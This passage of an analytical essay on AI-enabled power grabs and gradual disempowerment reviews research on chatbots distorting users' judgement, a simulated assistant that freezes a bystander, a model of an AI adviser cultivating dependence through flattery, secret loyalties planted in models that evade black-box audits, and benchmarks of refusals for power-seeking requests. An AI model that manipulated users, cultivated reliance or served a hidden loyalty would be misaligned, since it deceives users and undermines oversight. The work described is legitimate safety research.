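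Someone would still make each of those decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) applies the argument to armies, where commanders may conclude that AI is faster than human operators and possibly cheaper, and that refusing it would be irresponsible. A defence ministry could forbid replacing operators with AI. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might insist on its adversaries keeping people in control, because it would have more to fear from machines without human compassion. Human judgment mattered in September 1983, when Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his intuition and declared a false alarm.

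Many institutions therefore share responsibility for gradual disempowerment. A regulator can set rules for hospitals, and a parliament can set rules for ministries. They may be afraid to do so while their competitors automate, but they would still be responsible.

### How would anyone know that a remedy had worked?

A successful defence against coups produces no visible event. Fujimoto and Benz quote a history of nuclear strategy that describes the same problem with deterrence, which "succeeds when nothing happens". Ten years without an AI-enabled coup might mean that the safeguards were good or that nobody had tried.

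Researchers can at least test individual safeguards. For instance, they can train a model to have a secret loyalty and count how often auditors find it. A high detection rate would be encouraging but not conclusive. As 80,000 Hours points out, real auditors might not get enough access to a company's systems.

Researchers studying gradual disempowerment first have to decide what to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and treats the chance of losing that influence permanently as a separate quantity. Both matter, because people under temporary emergency rule might have little influence now but be likely to regain it, while citizens of a comfortable, heavily automated country might still have some influence but be about to lose it for good.

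Someone still has to choose which kinds of influence count, and whose. If one person decided everything, humanity would in a sense still be in control, but almost everyone would have lost their say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its scale leaves open how influence is distributed among people.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a more exact definition for a single person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified notation, the person's disempowerment at time t is

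D(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is the value the person could have achieved without the adviser, and V(t) is the value of where their behaviour is now leading, both judged by their original goals. E is the average over the ways the interaction might go. Suppose someone could have reached 80 on some scale alone, but can expect only 65 after years of following the advice. Their disempowerment is 80 − 65 = 15, a figure that a helpful adviser would lower.

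This definition would be hard to apply to a whole society, because someone would have to estimate how people would have fared without AI and then combine the results for people who want different things. It also assumes that the person's goals stay the same. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* leaves to future work the case in which an adviser changes what the person wants, but such changes are much of what people fear from AI's influence on culture. If AI persuaded voters that they no longer wanted a say in government, they might not feel that they had lost anything.

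Fujimoto and Benz also think the concept still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military AI alone. They suggest that, once it is clearer, researchers might detect the decline with methods similar to forecasting from past data or following the same subjects over many years. Such methods need records from before the decline, so the lack of a good measure is a reason to start collecting data early. Workers' share of output would be one obvious candidate, though it would be a poor measure of voters' influence.

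### Are the forces too strong?

Power concentration may be a clear problem and still be impossible to solve, which 80,000 Hours considers one of the main arguments against working on it. If self-improving AI systems gave one developer exclusive access to vastly superior AI, that developer alone might decide what happened next. Most of those who stand to gain from concentrated power are already powerful and could fight proposed remedies or hide what they were doing.

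80,000 Hours replies that a broad coalition could form against any group that tried to take control, because nearly everyone else would lose, including most powerful people. But the coalition would have to recognise the danger in time, and the organisation also worries that rapid change and deliberate deception could prevent that.

The argument from strong forces is weaker for coups than for other kinds of power concentration, because preventing a coup does not require anyone to stop automation. An army can buy robots and still refuse to let one person command them alone. But if the owners of AI grow rich because machines are cheaper than workers, a government has to slow automation or take some of the proceeds from people who have become very influential.

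The forum post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* welcomes the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and treats gradual disempowerment as a major part of the problem with AI. But its writer knows of no good solutions and says that all known options "seem horrible, perhaps unthinkably so". One reason for such pessimism is that a country that kept people in charge might grow more slowly than its rivals or fight less effectively.

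Arms control offers some evidence about whether rivals can restrain themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and to ban a whole class of nuclear missiles, even though each feared the other. They could also verify some of these commitments. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

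Fujimoto and Benz, who favour arms control for AI, admit that nothing comparable exists for software. They think the treaty banning biological weapons is a closer parallel. Decades of negotiation have failed to give that treaty a formal inspection system, partly because private companies and many researchers do similar work and most of the technology also has peaceful uses. Even nuclear agreements can lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

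These precedents suggest that restraint would be difficult, but they are a poor guide to gradual disempowerment as a whole. Limiting the automation of offices and factories would probably be harder than limiting weapons, because countries would lose income every year rather than give up something they hope never to use. But a government could tax AI companies or protect citizens' rights without a treaty, as long as the cost did not drive too much business abroad. Nobody has tried enough of these measures to know how much resistance they would meet.

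### Could people deal with it later?

Even if people can act on a risk now, it may make sense to leave it for later. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks why people could not respond to the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge. By the time a coup or an AI takeover becomes apparent, it may be too late to resist, and the plotters or machines would be working to make it succeed. Gradual disempowerment would develop slowly enough for people to study it as it happened. They would understand it much better than anyone does today, and could use powerful AI to help, as long as the AI was not badly misaligned. In the most extreme case, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it.

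Shah and colleagues made a similar point about time when they left structural risks out of Google DeepMind's strategy. The argument for waiting is serious, because early work on a poorly understood problem can easily be wasted. A researcher who spent this year designing a tax on AI workers might later find that companies never organised their AI in a way the tax could cover.

The main reply is that the people and institutions expected to respond may have lost their influence by then. In 80,000 Hours' account of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the first companies and politicians to rely on AI do well, which encourages their competitors to copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price collapses, because the systems had the better strategy. Officials no longer understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. Sahoo expects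 people to keep their votes and formal authority even then.

The example of the English aristocracy that Duvenaud gave Wiblin suggests that seeing the danger would not be enough. A strong reason to act also would not help people who had nothing left to bargain with. In the milder form of disempowerment, where people are comfortable but have little say, they might not have a strong reason to act.

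It is also uncertain whether AI advice could prevent these harms. One defender of the gradual disempowerment idea asked Davidson why political leaders so often choose or listen to bad advisers today, if good advice is enough to prevent disasters, and cited the writer Steve Byrnes, who calls this pattern "conservation of wisdom". Davidson liked the examples. He thought AI advisers might well warn people if everyone was about to die, but found it more plausible that they would not warn people well enough about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been.

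The two sides also disagree about whether the process has begun. One of the paper's authors thinks it has, and cites the race between AI developers. Davidson accepts that the problem will deserve attention while it is happening, so if it has begun, his argument no longer favours waiting. If it hasn't, it still makes sense to prepare what would be difficult to create later, such as early records of human influence, or laws that would be hard to pass once citizens had less power.

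None of this justifies delaying work on power grabs. Davidson argues for waiting by contrasting gradual disempowerment with coups, which may leave no time to respond. But a slow concentration of wealth without a coup would be as visible as gradual disempowerment, so by his reasoning some work on that could wait too.

### Could the work do harm?

For power grabs, the more serious objection is that people may act on the risk badly. 80,000 Hours warns that campaigns could give plotters ideas, start a scramble for power, or provoke opposition from people who hope to gain from concentrated power.

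A remedy can also move the danger from one group to another. Suppose a law lets a ministry inspect and control an AI company's systems. That would make it harder for the company's head to hide a secret loyalty in them, but easier for officials to use them to seize power themselves. Tighter security at AI companies involves a similar trade-off. It keeps the technology in fewer hands for longer, which concentrates power a little, but it also stops people from tampering with models. 80,000 Hours thinks the benefit is probably greater.

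These dangers are part of why 80,000 Hours advises most people only to bear the risk in mind for now. An engineer at an AI company who did so might notice that a new access rule gave one executive too much control, even if her job had nothing to do with coups. For people who do work on the problem, 80,000 Hours recommends projects that a plotter would find hard to exploit. He could do little with a better audit but might learn from a detailed account of how to seize a country. The 80,000 Hours profile itself outlines several routes to a power grab, so the organization evidently thinks some publicity is worth the risk.

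80,000 Hours answers doubts about tractability by saying that nobody knows yet what works, because so few people have tried anything. That is a good reply to anyone who calls the problem hopeless, but a weaker reply to the argument that trying to solve it could do harm, because nobody knows how often such work backfires either. This uncertainty supports a modest amount of careful research, with critics who can stop a bad idea, more than it supports a mass campaign.

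Work on gradual disempowerment has less potential to inspire a villain, since nobody needs to plot anything. Other people might still misuse the idea.

### A name for the research

The AI researcher Richard Ngo predicted on a forum that people would misuse the term "gradual disempowerment". He compared it with the writings of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Ngo thinks many of these were valuable, but that they also helped people justify, as "AI safety", work that was not meant to apply to much more powerful systems, especially inside AI companies. He preferred to group his own research under headings such as "understanding power", and doubted that a movement built around one type of danger would be productive.

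One of the paper's authors replied that this mostly did not match his experience. He said that he and his coauthors already used a different label, "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", when they encouraged others to study the subject. He argued that a field of study and a process within it need separate names, and that "understanding power" was too vague to bring researchers together. He also thought the idea was a poor excuse for routine work at an AI company. In his experience, those who preferred not to think about it included people who expected AI to kill everyone soon, people who trusted a favourite company to build AI well, and people who wanted a neat technical puzzle that didn't involve thinking about who holds power.

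Ngo answered that the people involved so far were mostly sincere. He expected the misuse to come later, from people who found talk of an AI takeover embarrassing and wanted a milder way to belong to the AI safety movement. Other participants feared that campaigners would use the term mainly for AI's present-day harms, or that political parties would take opposite sides on it. Nobody in the exchange offered much evidence of misuse so far.

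Ngo softened his position on the term, saying he would still use it for the specific danger but not as the name of a research community. He conceded that "understanding power" was not an adequate replacement and instead suggested something like "empowering humans", which he thought could address both AI takeover and gradual disempowerment if researchers developed it into a proper field.

That name has the advantage of describing a goal. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, another defender of the paper had accepted that it was unclear, even in principle, what could make its supporters happy about the long-term future. But a president with a robot army would also count as an empowered human, so researchers would still have to say how power should be shared. Otherwise, a project to empower humans could help a few of them rule the rest.

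### Where the objection holds

| Objection | Power grabs | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed chain of events | Mostly wrong | Mostly right after the first step |
| No one is responsible | Wrong, but those responsible may be the danger | Right about the whole process, wrong about many single decisions |
| No measure of success | Partly right | Right so far |
| The forces are too strong | Unproven, and less plausible for coups than for economic concentration | Unproven |
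| Better to wait | Wrong | Partly right about remedies, wrong about early records |
| The work may do harm | A serious concern | A smaller concern, mainly about misuse of the idea |

People can already act on the risk of power grabs by testing AI systems and writing rules about who commands them. What researchers know about gradual disempowerment is still too diffuse to justify relying heavily on any one remedy yet. Giving up on either risk would be justified only if the forces driving it were overwhelming, and the evidence for that is mostly a few analogies and the failure of a small number of people to find a solution.

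## What have attempts to measure or reduce these risks achieved?

Nobody can yet measure how much influence people have over their institutions. Since late 2025, researchers have measured narrower things, such as how often a chatbot might distort its users' judgement and how often it refuses to help someone take power. How relevant these measurements are to the larger risks depends on what each study counted.

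### Disempowerment in conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy before wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that does not express her view.

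To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe reality distortion.

| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
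| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs of actual distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actual distortion of actions | 0.018% |
| Signs of actual distortion of value judgements | None found |

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they did next. They draw a comparison with a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates a potential for disempowerment, but the patient loses nothing if the doctor acts in their interests. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a message to a partner may get exactly what they wanted to say. The study counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained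 a sign of it, such as a user who regretted sending a message because "it wasn't me". Few people return to a chatbot to report such regrets, so the true rates are probably higher.

The rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have a severe potential to distort beliefs. The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

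In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the model, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training models on such ratings might make the problem worse. But when the researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict the answers that people will like, it had little effect on how common disempowering answers were.

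The ratings are only approximate. The AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study also covered only one company's product, Claude, and looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person who came to rely on Claude over months.

The study's definition of disempowerment is a bigger limitation for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By that standard, a citizen whose work, taxes and vote no longer mattered would not be disempowered as long as she understood her position and acted on her own values. They do suggest a link between this kind of disempowerment and the gradual kind. Before AI systems replace workers, teams of people and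 AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI distorts those teams' judgement, a growing share of important work will stop reflecting human values. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Help for one person at another's expense

An AI system can also disempower people who never use it. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, making it harder for everyone else to meet. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in a simulation on a five-by-five grid.

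Each grid contains a user, a bystander and an assistant, along with walls and boxes that block the way. The user and the bystander walk towards their own goals, and when either reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error to help only the user. Yang and colleagues measured how much the bystander's next three actions affect what happens afterwards, using a version of the empowerment measure that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested for robots. They then calculated

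D = J(random) − J(trained)

where J is the bystander's empowerment added up over a run, first with an assistant that acts at random and then with the trained one. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to keep as many options as possible open for the user, and others to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. The table shows how often each kind disempowered the bystander in 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

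| What the assistant could do | Keeps the user's options open | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both the lowest and the highest rates come from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. In the layouts that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. They suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes. The other kind of assistant assumes the bystander will move at random when it estimates the user's options, so it gains less by stopping those movements. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the difference must come from the objective, because the layouts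 and abilities were the same for both.

An assistant could also do harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the empowerment of both people. Across 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Even with a technical fix, someone still has to decide how to share power because, as the researchers acknowledge, nothing in the mathematics determines whom an assistant should favour. They gave both people equal weight.

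The study is evidence that harm to third parties depends partly on the objective a developer chooses, but its percentages do not show how often real assistants harm other people. The simulated bystander never learns from experience and cannot complain to anyone, whereas a real colleague would soon object to losing every meeting room.

### When an adviser gains from dependence

The mathematical model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, published in August 2026, shows when an AI adviser would benefit from making someone dependent on it. The adviser wants the person's approval. In each round of a conversation, it can give the most useful answer or "cultivate" reliance, for instance through flattery. If e is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, cultivation raises it to

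e + h(1 − e)

where h is how strongly the message builds reliance. Cultivation costs the adviser some approval now, because the answer is a little less useful. But it earns more approval in every later round, because people who already defer to an adviser question it less.

In the paper's example, a message that cultivates reliance loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval and raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in each later round. The adviser values each round 5 per cent less than the one before. In a 15-round conversation, sending such a message in the first round gains about 0.097 units over the other 14, less than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser does better to answer honestly. With 16 rounds, the gain is about 0.102, and the adviser does better to send it. With no limit on length, the adviser would keep cultivating reliance until nearly half of the person's behaviour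 followed its advice.

A 15-round safety test would therefore miss an adviser that cultivated dependence only in longer conversations. Checking only at launch that people do not rely too much on the adviser would not help either, because the conversations change how much they rely on it. By contrast, a fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits how much control the person can lose in future, and regularly wiping the adviser's memory of the person can remove its incentive to cultivate dependence. Neither safeguard reverses past harm, and both also limit a helpful adviser.

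The model uses no data about people, and its threshold would change with different numbers. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied fit the model's assumption that people approve of advisers they defer to, but they do not show that Claude cultivated reliance to win approval. The paper's guarantee also covers only a single relationship. A regulator might impose a cap on a company's chatbot, but the regulator's staff may take advice from chatbots too.

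### Searching for secret loyalties

Researchers have proposed several measures against power grabs. Auditors could look for secret loyalties. Developers could train AI systems to follow the law even when a leader orders them to break it. Giving several institutions access to equally capable AI would stop one group from having the only strong system. Companies could disclose what their systems can do and whose instructions those systems follow, and laws could protect employees who report a plot. Together these measures address all three conditions that Forethought thinks make a coup more likely.

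Audits have produced the clearest results so far, and they are not encouraging. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could examine small test models only from outside seldom detected the loyalties planted in them, while checks of the training data did better. This suggests that auditors need access to a company's records as well as its models, and only the company or the law can give them that access.

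*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., ICML 2026) also reports a case outside the laboratory, in which a leading, publicly available AI model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model may have picked up this habit by accident, so the case does not prove a secret loyalty, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines as one that somebody deliberately caused and did not disclose. But people outside the company could see the habit, which is some reason to think that they can detect crude favouritism.

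### What developers tell their models

Developers now publish rules for their models' behavior, some of which cover seizures of power. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the passage, which compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution also counts an illegitimate seizure of power by Anthropic employees among the worst possible outcomes. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the constitution is stricter than earlier versions and requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

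OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the company's models to conduct mass surveillance, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. But OpenAI does not want its models to judge for themselves what is good for humanity. It explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that models should follow a chain of command, which includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

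These approaches fail in different ways. If a chief executive ordered a model to help him take over a government, a model trained to object might refuse, while a model trained to obey a chain of command would need a rule in that chain forbidding the takeover in order to refuse. But a model that decides which orders are legitimate might disobey a lawful one. Under either approach, an executive planning a power grab could try to change the document or have staff train a separate model without it.

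The rules also leave gaps. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A military customer might want one of those specialised models. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that the language of constitutions may obscure who has power over the model and who is accountable for it. Claude's constitution does not let outsiders enforce it against Anthropic in the way that courts can enforce a country's constitution against its government. Publishing the rules still helps, because auditors and employees can compare what a company promised with what its models do.

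### Do models refuse to help people take power?

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. It used 576 requests for help with gaining power or taking it away. A request might involve a promotion that would displace the user's boss or a licence that a competitor now holds. None named a method or proposed anything explicitly illegal. Another 192 requests had nothing to do with power but gave the models other reasons to refuse, for example by asking for dark fiction.

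| What the user wanted | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something unrelated to power that a model might refuse | 20.3% |

The models refused 13.8 per cent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 per cent of requests to take power from a whole society. Refusals showed no such rise for requests unrelated to power, so the models seem to respond to the size of the group that would lose power and not only to a sensitive tone. But they still gave at least some help with nearly six in ten requests to take power from a society.

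Martorell and colleagues tested how often models refuse lawful requests for help in gaining power, and found average refusal rates from about 1 to 35 per cent. Low rates are hard to call a failure, because people in a democracy compete for power all the time, and a model that refused to help anyone win it would also refuse to help the opposition. The differences between models are more worrying, because a plotter could choose a model that refuses less, or keep trying after a refusal. The researchers tested only each model's first answer, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a preliminary test on eight models suggests that reasoning makes refusals rarer.

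The models were more likely to refuse users who said they were AI agents, which might slow the transfer of power from people to machines. But an agent could avoid being refused by claiming to be human. Martorell and colleagues also found that models refused more often when American users wanted to take power from people in other countries than when the roles were reversed. The researchers do not know how such biases would affect the real distribution of power.

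Tests of whether models would help authoritarian governments had similarly mixed results. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models using more than 2,100 real examples of states trying to influence public opinion abroad. Most of the models would help with such campaigns at least some of the time. All but one of the Chinese-developed models were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to help with well-founded criticism of China than with comparable harmless claims. This gap may simply reflect Chinese censorship rules, but it shows that researchers can measure whose interests a model's refusals protect.

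*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models with psychological questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes. All the models gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers. That share fell significantly on more realistic tasks, so a questionnaire alone would have exaggerated the problem. A simple instruction made 15 of the 17 models promote more authoritarian views, so a government that writes its own instructions might undo a public chatbot's good behaviour.

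### Measures that depend on institutions

Results for shared access and whistleblower protection are harder to find, since neither is a property of a model. OpenAI has at least recognised the problem that shared access would address. In April 2026 it published new principles that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), focus more on power than its 2018 charter did. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reports that in these principles OpenAI warns of power gathering in a few companies and promises wide access to the technology.

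The promise does not forbid the limits OpenAI later placed on who can use Astra's cyber skills, so a general commitment to share access guarantees little. Preventing a power grab would require access for the institutions that are supposed to restrain a company or a president, such as courts and legislatures. Millions of customers with a weaker model could not check what a few insiders were doing with the strongest one.

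If whistleblower protection deterred plots to seize power, there would be no reports to count, but researchers could still ask employees whether they know how to report a plot and whether they expect to keep their jobs if they report one.

### Does measurement repeat the filter?

The studies show that at least some researchers do not apply a strict tractability filter, which would have excluded these problems altogether. But they still openly choose which part of a problem to study based on what research can do. Sharma and colleagues write that they chose a form of individual disempowerment that is "tractable to investigate". Kwon and colleagues argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret loyalties require technical solutions and offer a "tractable defensive foothold".

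Formation Research, where Lamerton works, says it chose to study secret loyalties because it considers them important, tractable and neglected, which are terms that funders use. It wants to turn its results into "shovel-ready interventions" for AI companies and governments. It had earlier received a Future of Life Institute grant to study the much broader question of how likely a power structure is to become permanent. One organisation's projects cannot establish a trend, but they show how a researcher who starts by studying entrenched power can end up testing models.

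Narrowing a problem to one part does little harm if solving that part would help with the whole. Work on secret loyalties meets that condition fairly well, because the head of an AI company would probably need secretly loyal AI systems to take over a state. The conversation study meets it less well, because even if Anthropic eliminated severe distortion, AI could still replace most workers and the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe would continue.

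| Part of the problem | What these studies reach | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A company head with secretly loyal AI | Whether auditors can find the loyalty | Whether the company lets them look |
| A president with openly loyal AI | Whether public models refuse some requests | Systems that a government commissions for itself |
| People's judgement | Whether a chatbot might distort it | Whether institutions still respond to it |
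| The state's need for its citizens | Almost nothing | Tax bases and elections |
| The pressure to automate | Almost nothing | Competition between companies and between states |

The omissions in the last two rows could be measured. A finance ministry already knows how much of its revenue comes from wages and from company profits, and could publish the figures every year. A parliament could record how many of its laws AI systems drafted. Neither task requires access to a model or machine learning skills, so the difficulty of measurement cannot be the only reason these studies concentrate on AI systems. Another may be the division of labour between engineers and social scientists.

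Access to data also influences what researchers study. Anthropic could supply 1.5 million conversations because it owned them. An outsider could repeat the study on another chatbot using the classification prompts that Sharma and colleagues published, but would need permission from the chatbot's company to see users' conversations. The companies whose power worries critics can therefore decide how much anyone learns about their influence, unless a law obliges them to share the data.

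Competition between states may also favour the narrower measures. Armies have their own reason to audit the AI they buy, because they don't want weapons that secretly obey the manufacturer, and an audit doesn't make the weapons weaker. But a government that kept people in jobs so that it would still depend on them might fall behind its rivals. If so, states could adopt good defences against secret loyalties and still do nothing to slow gradual disempowerment.
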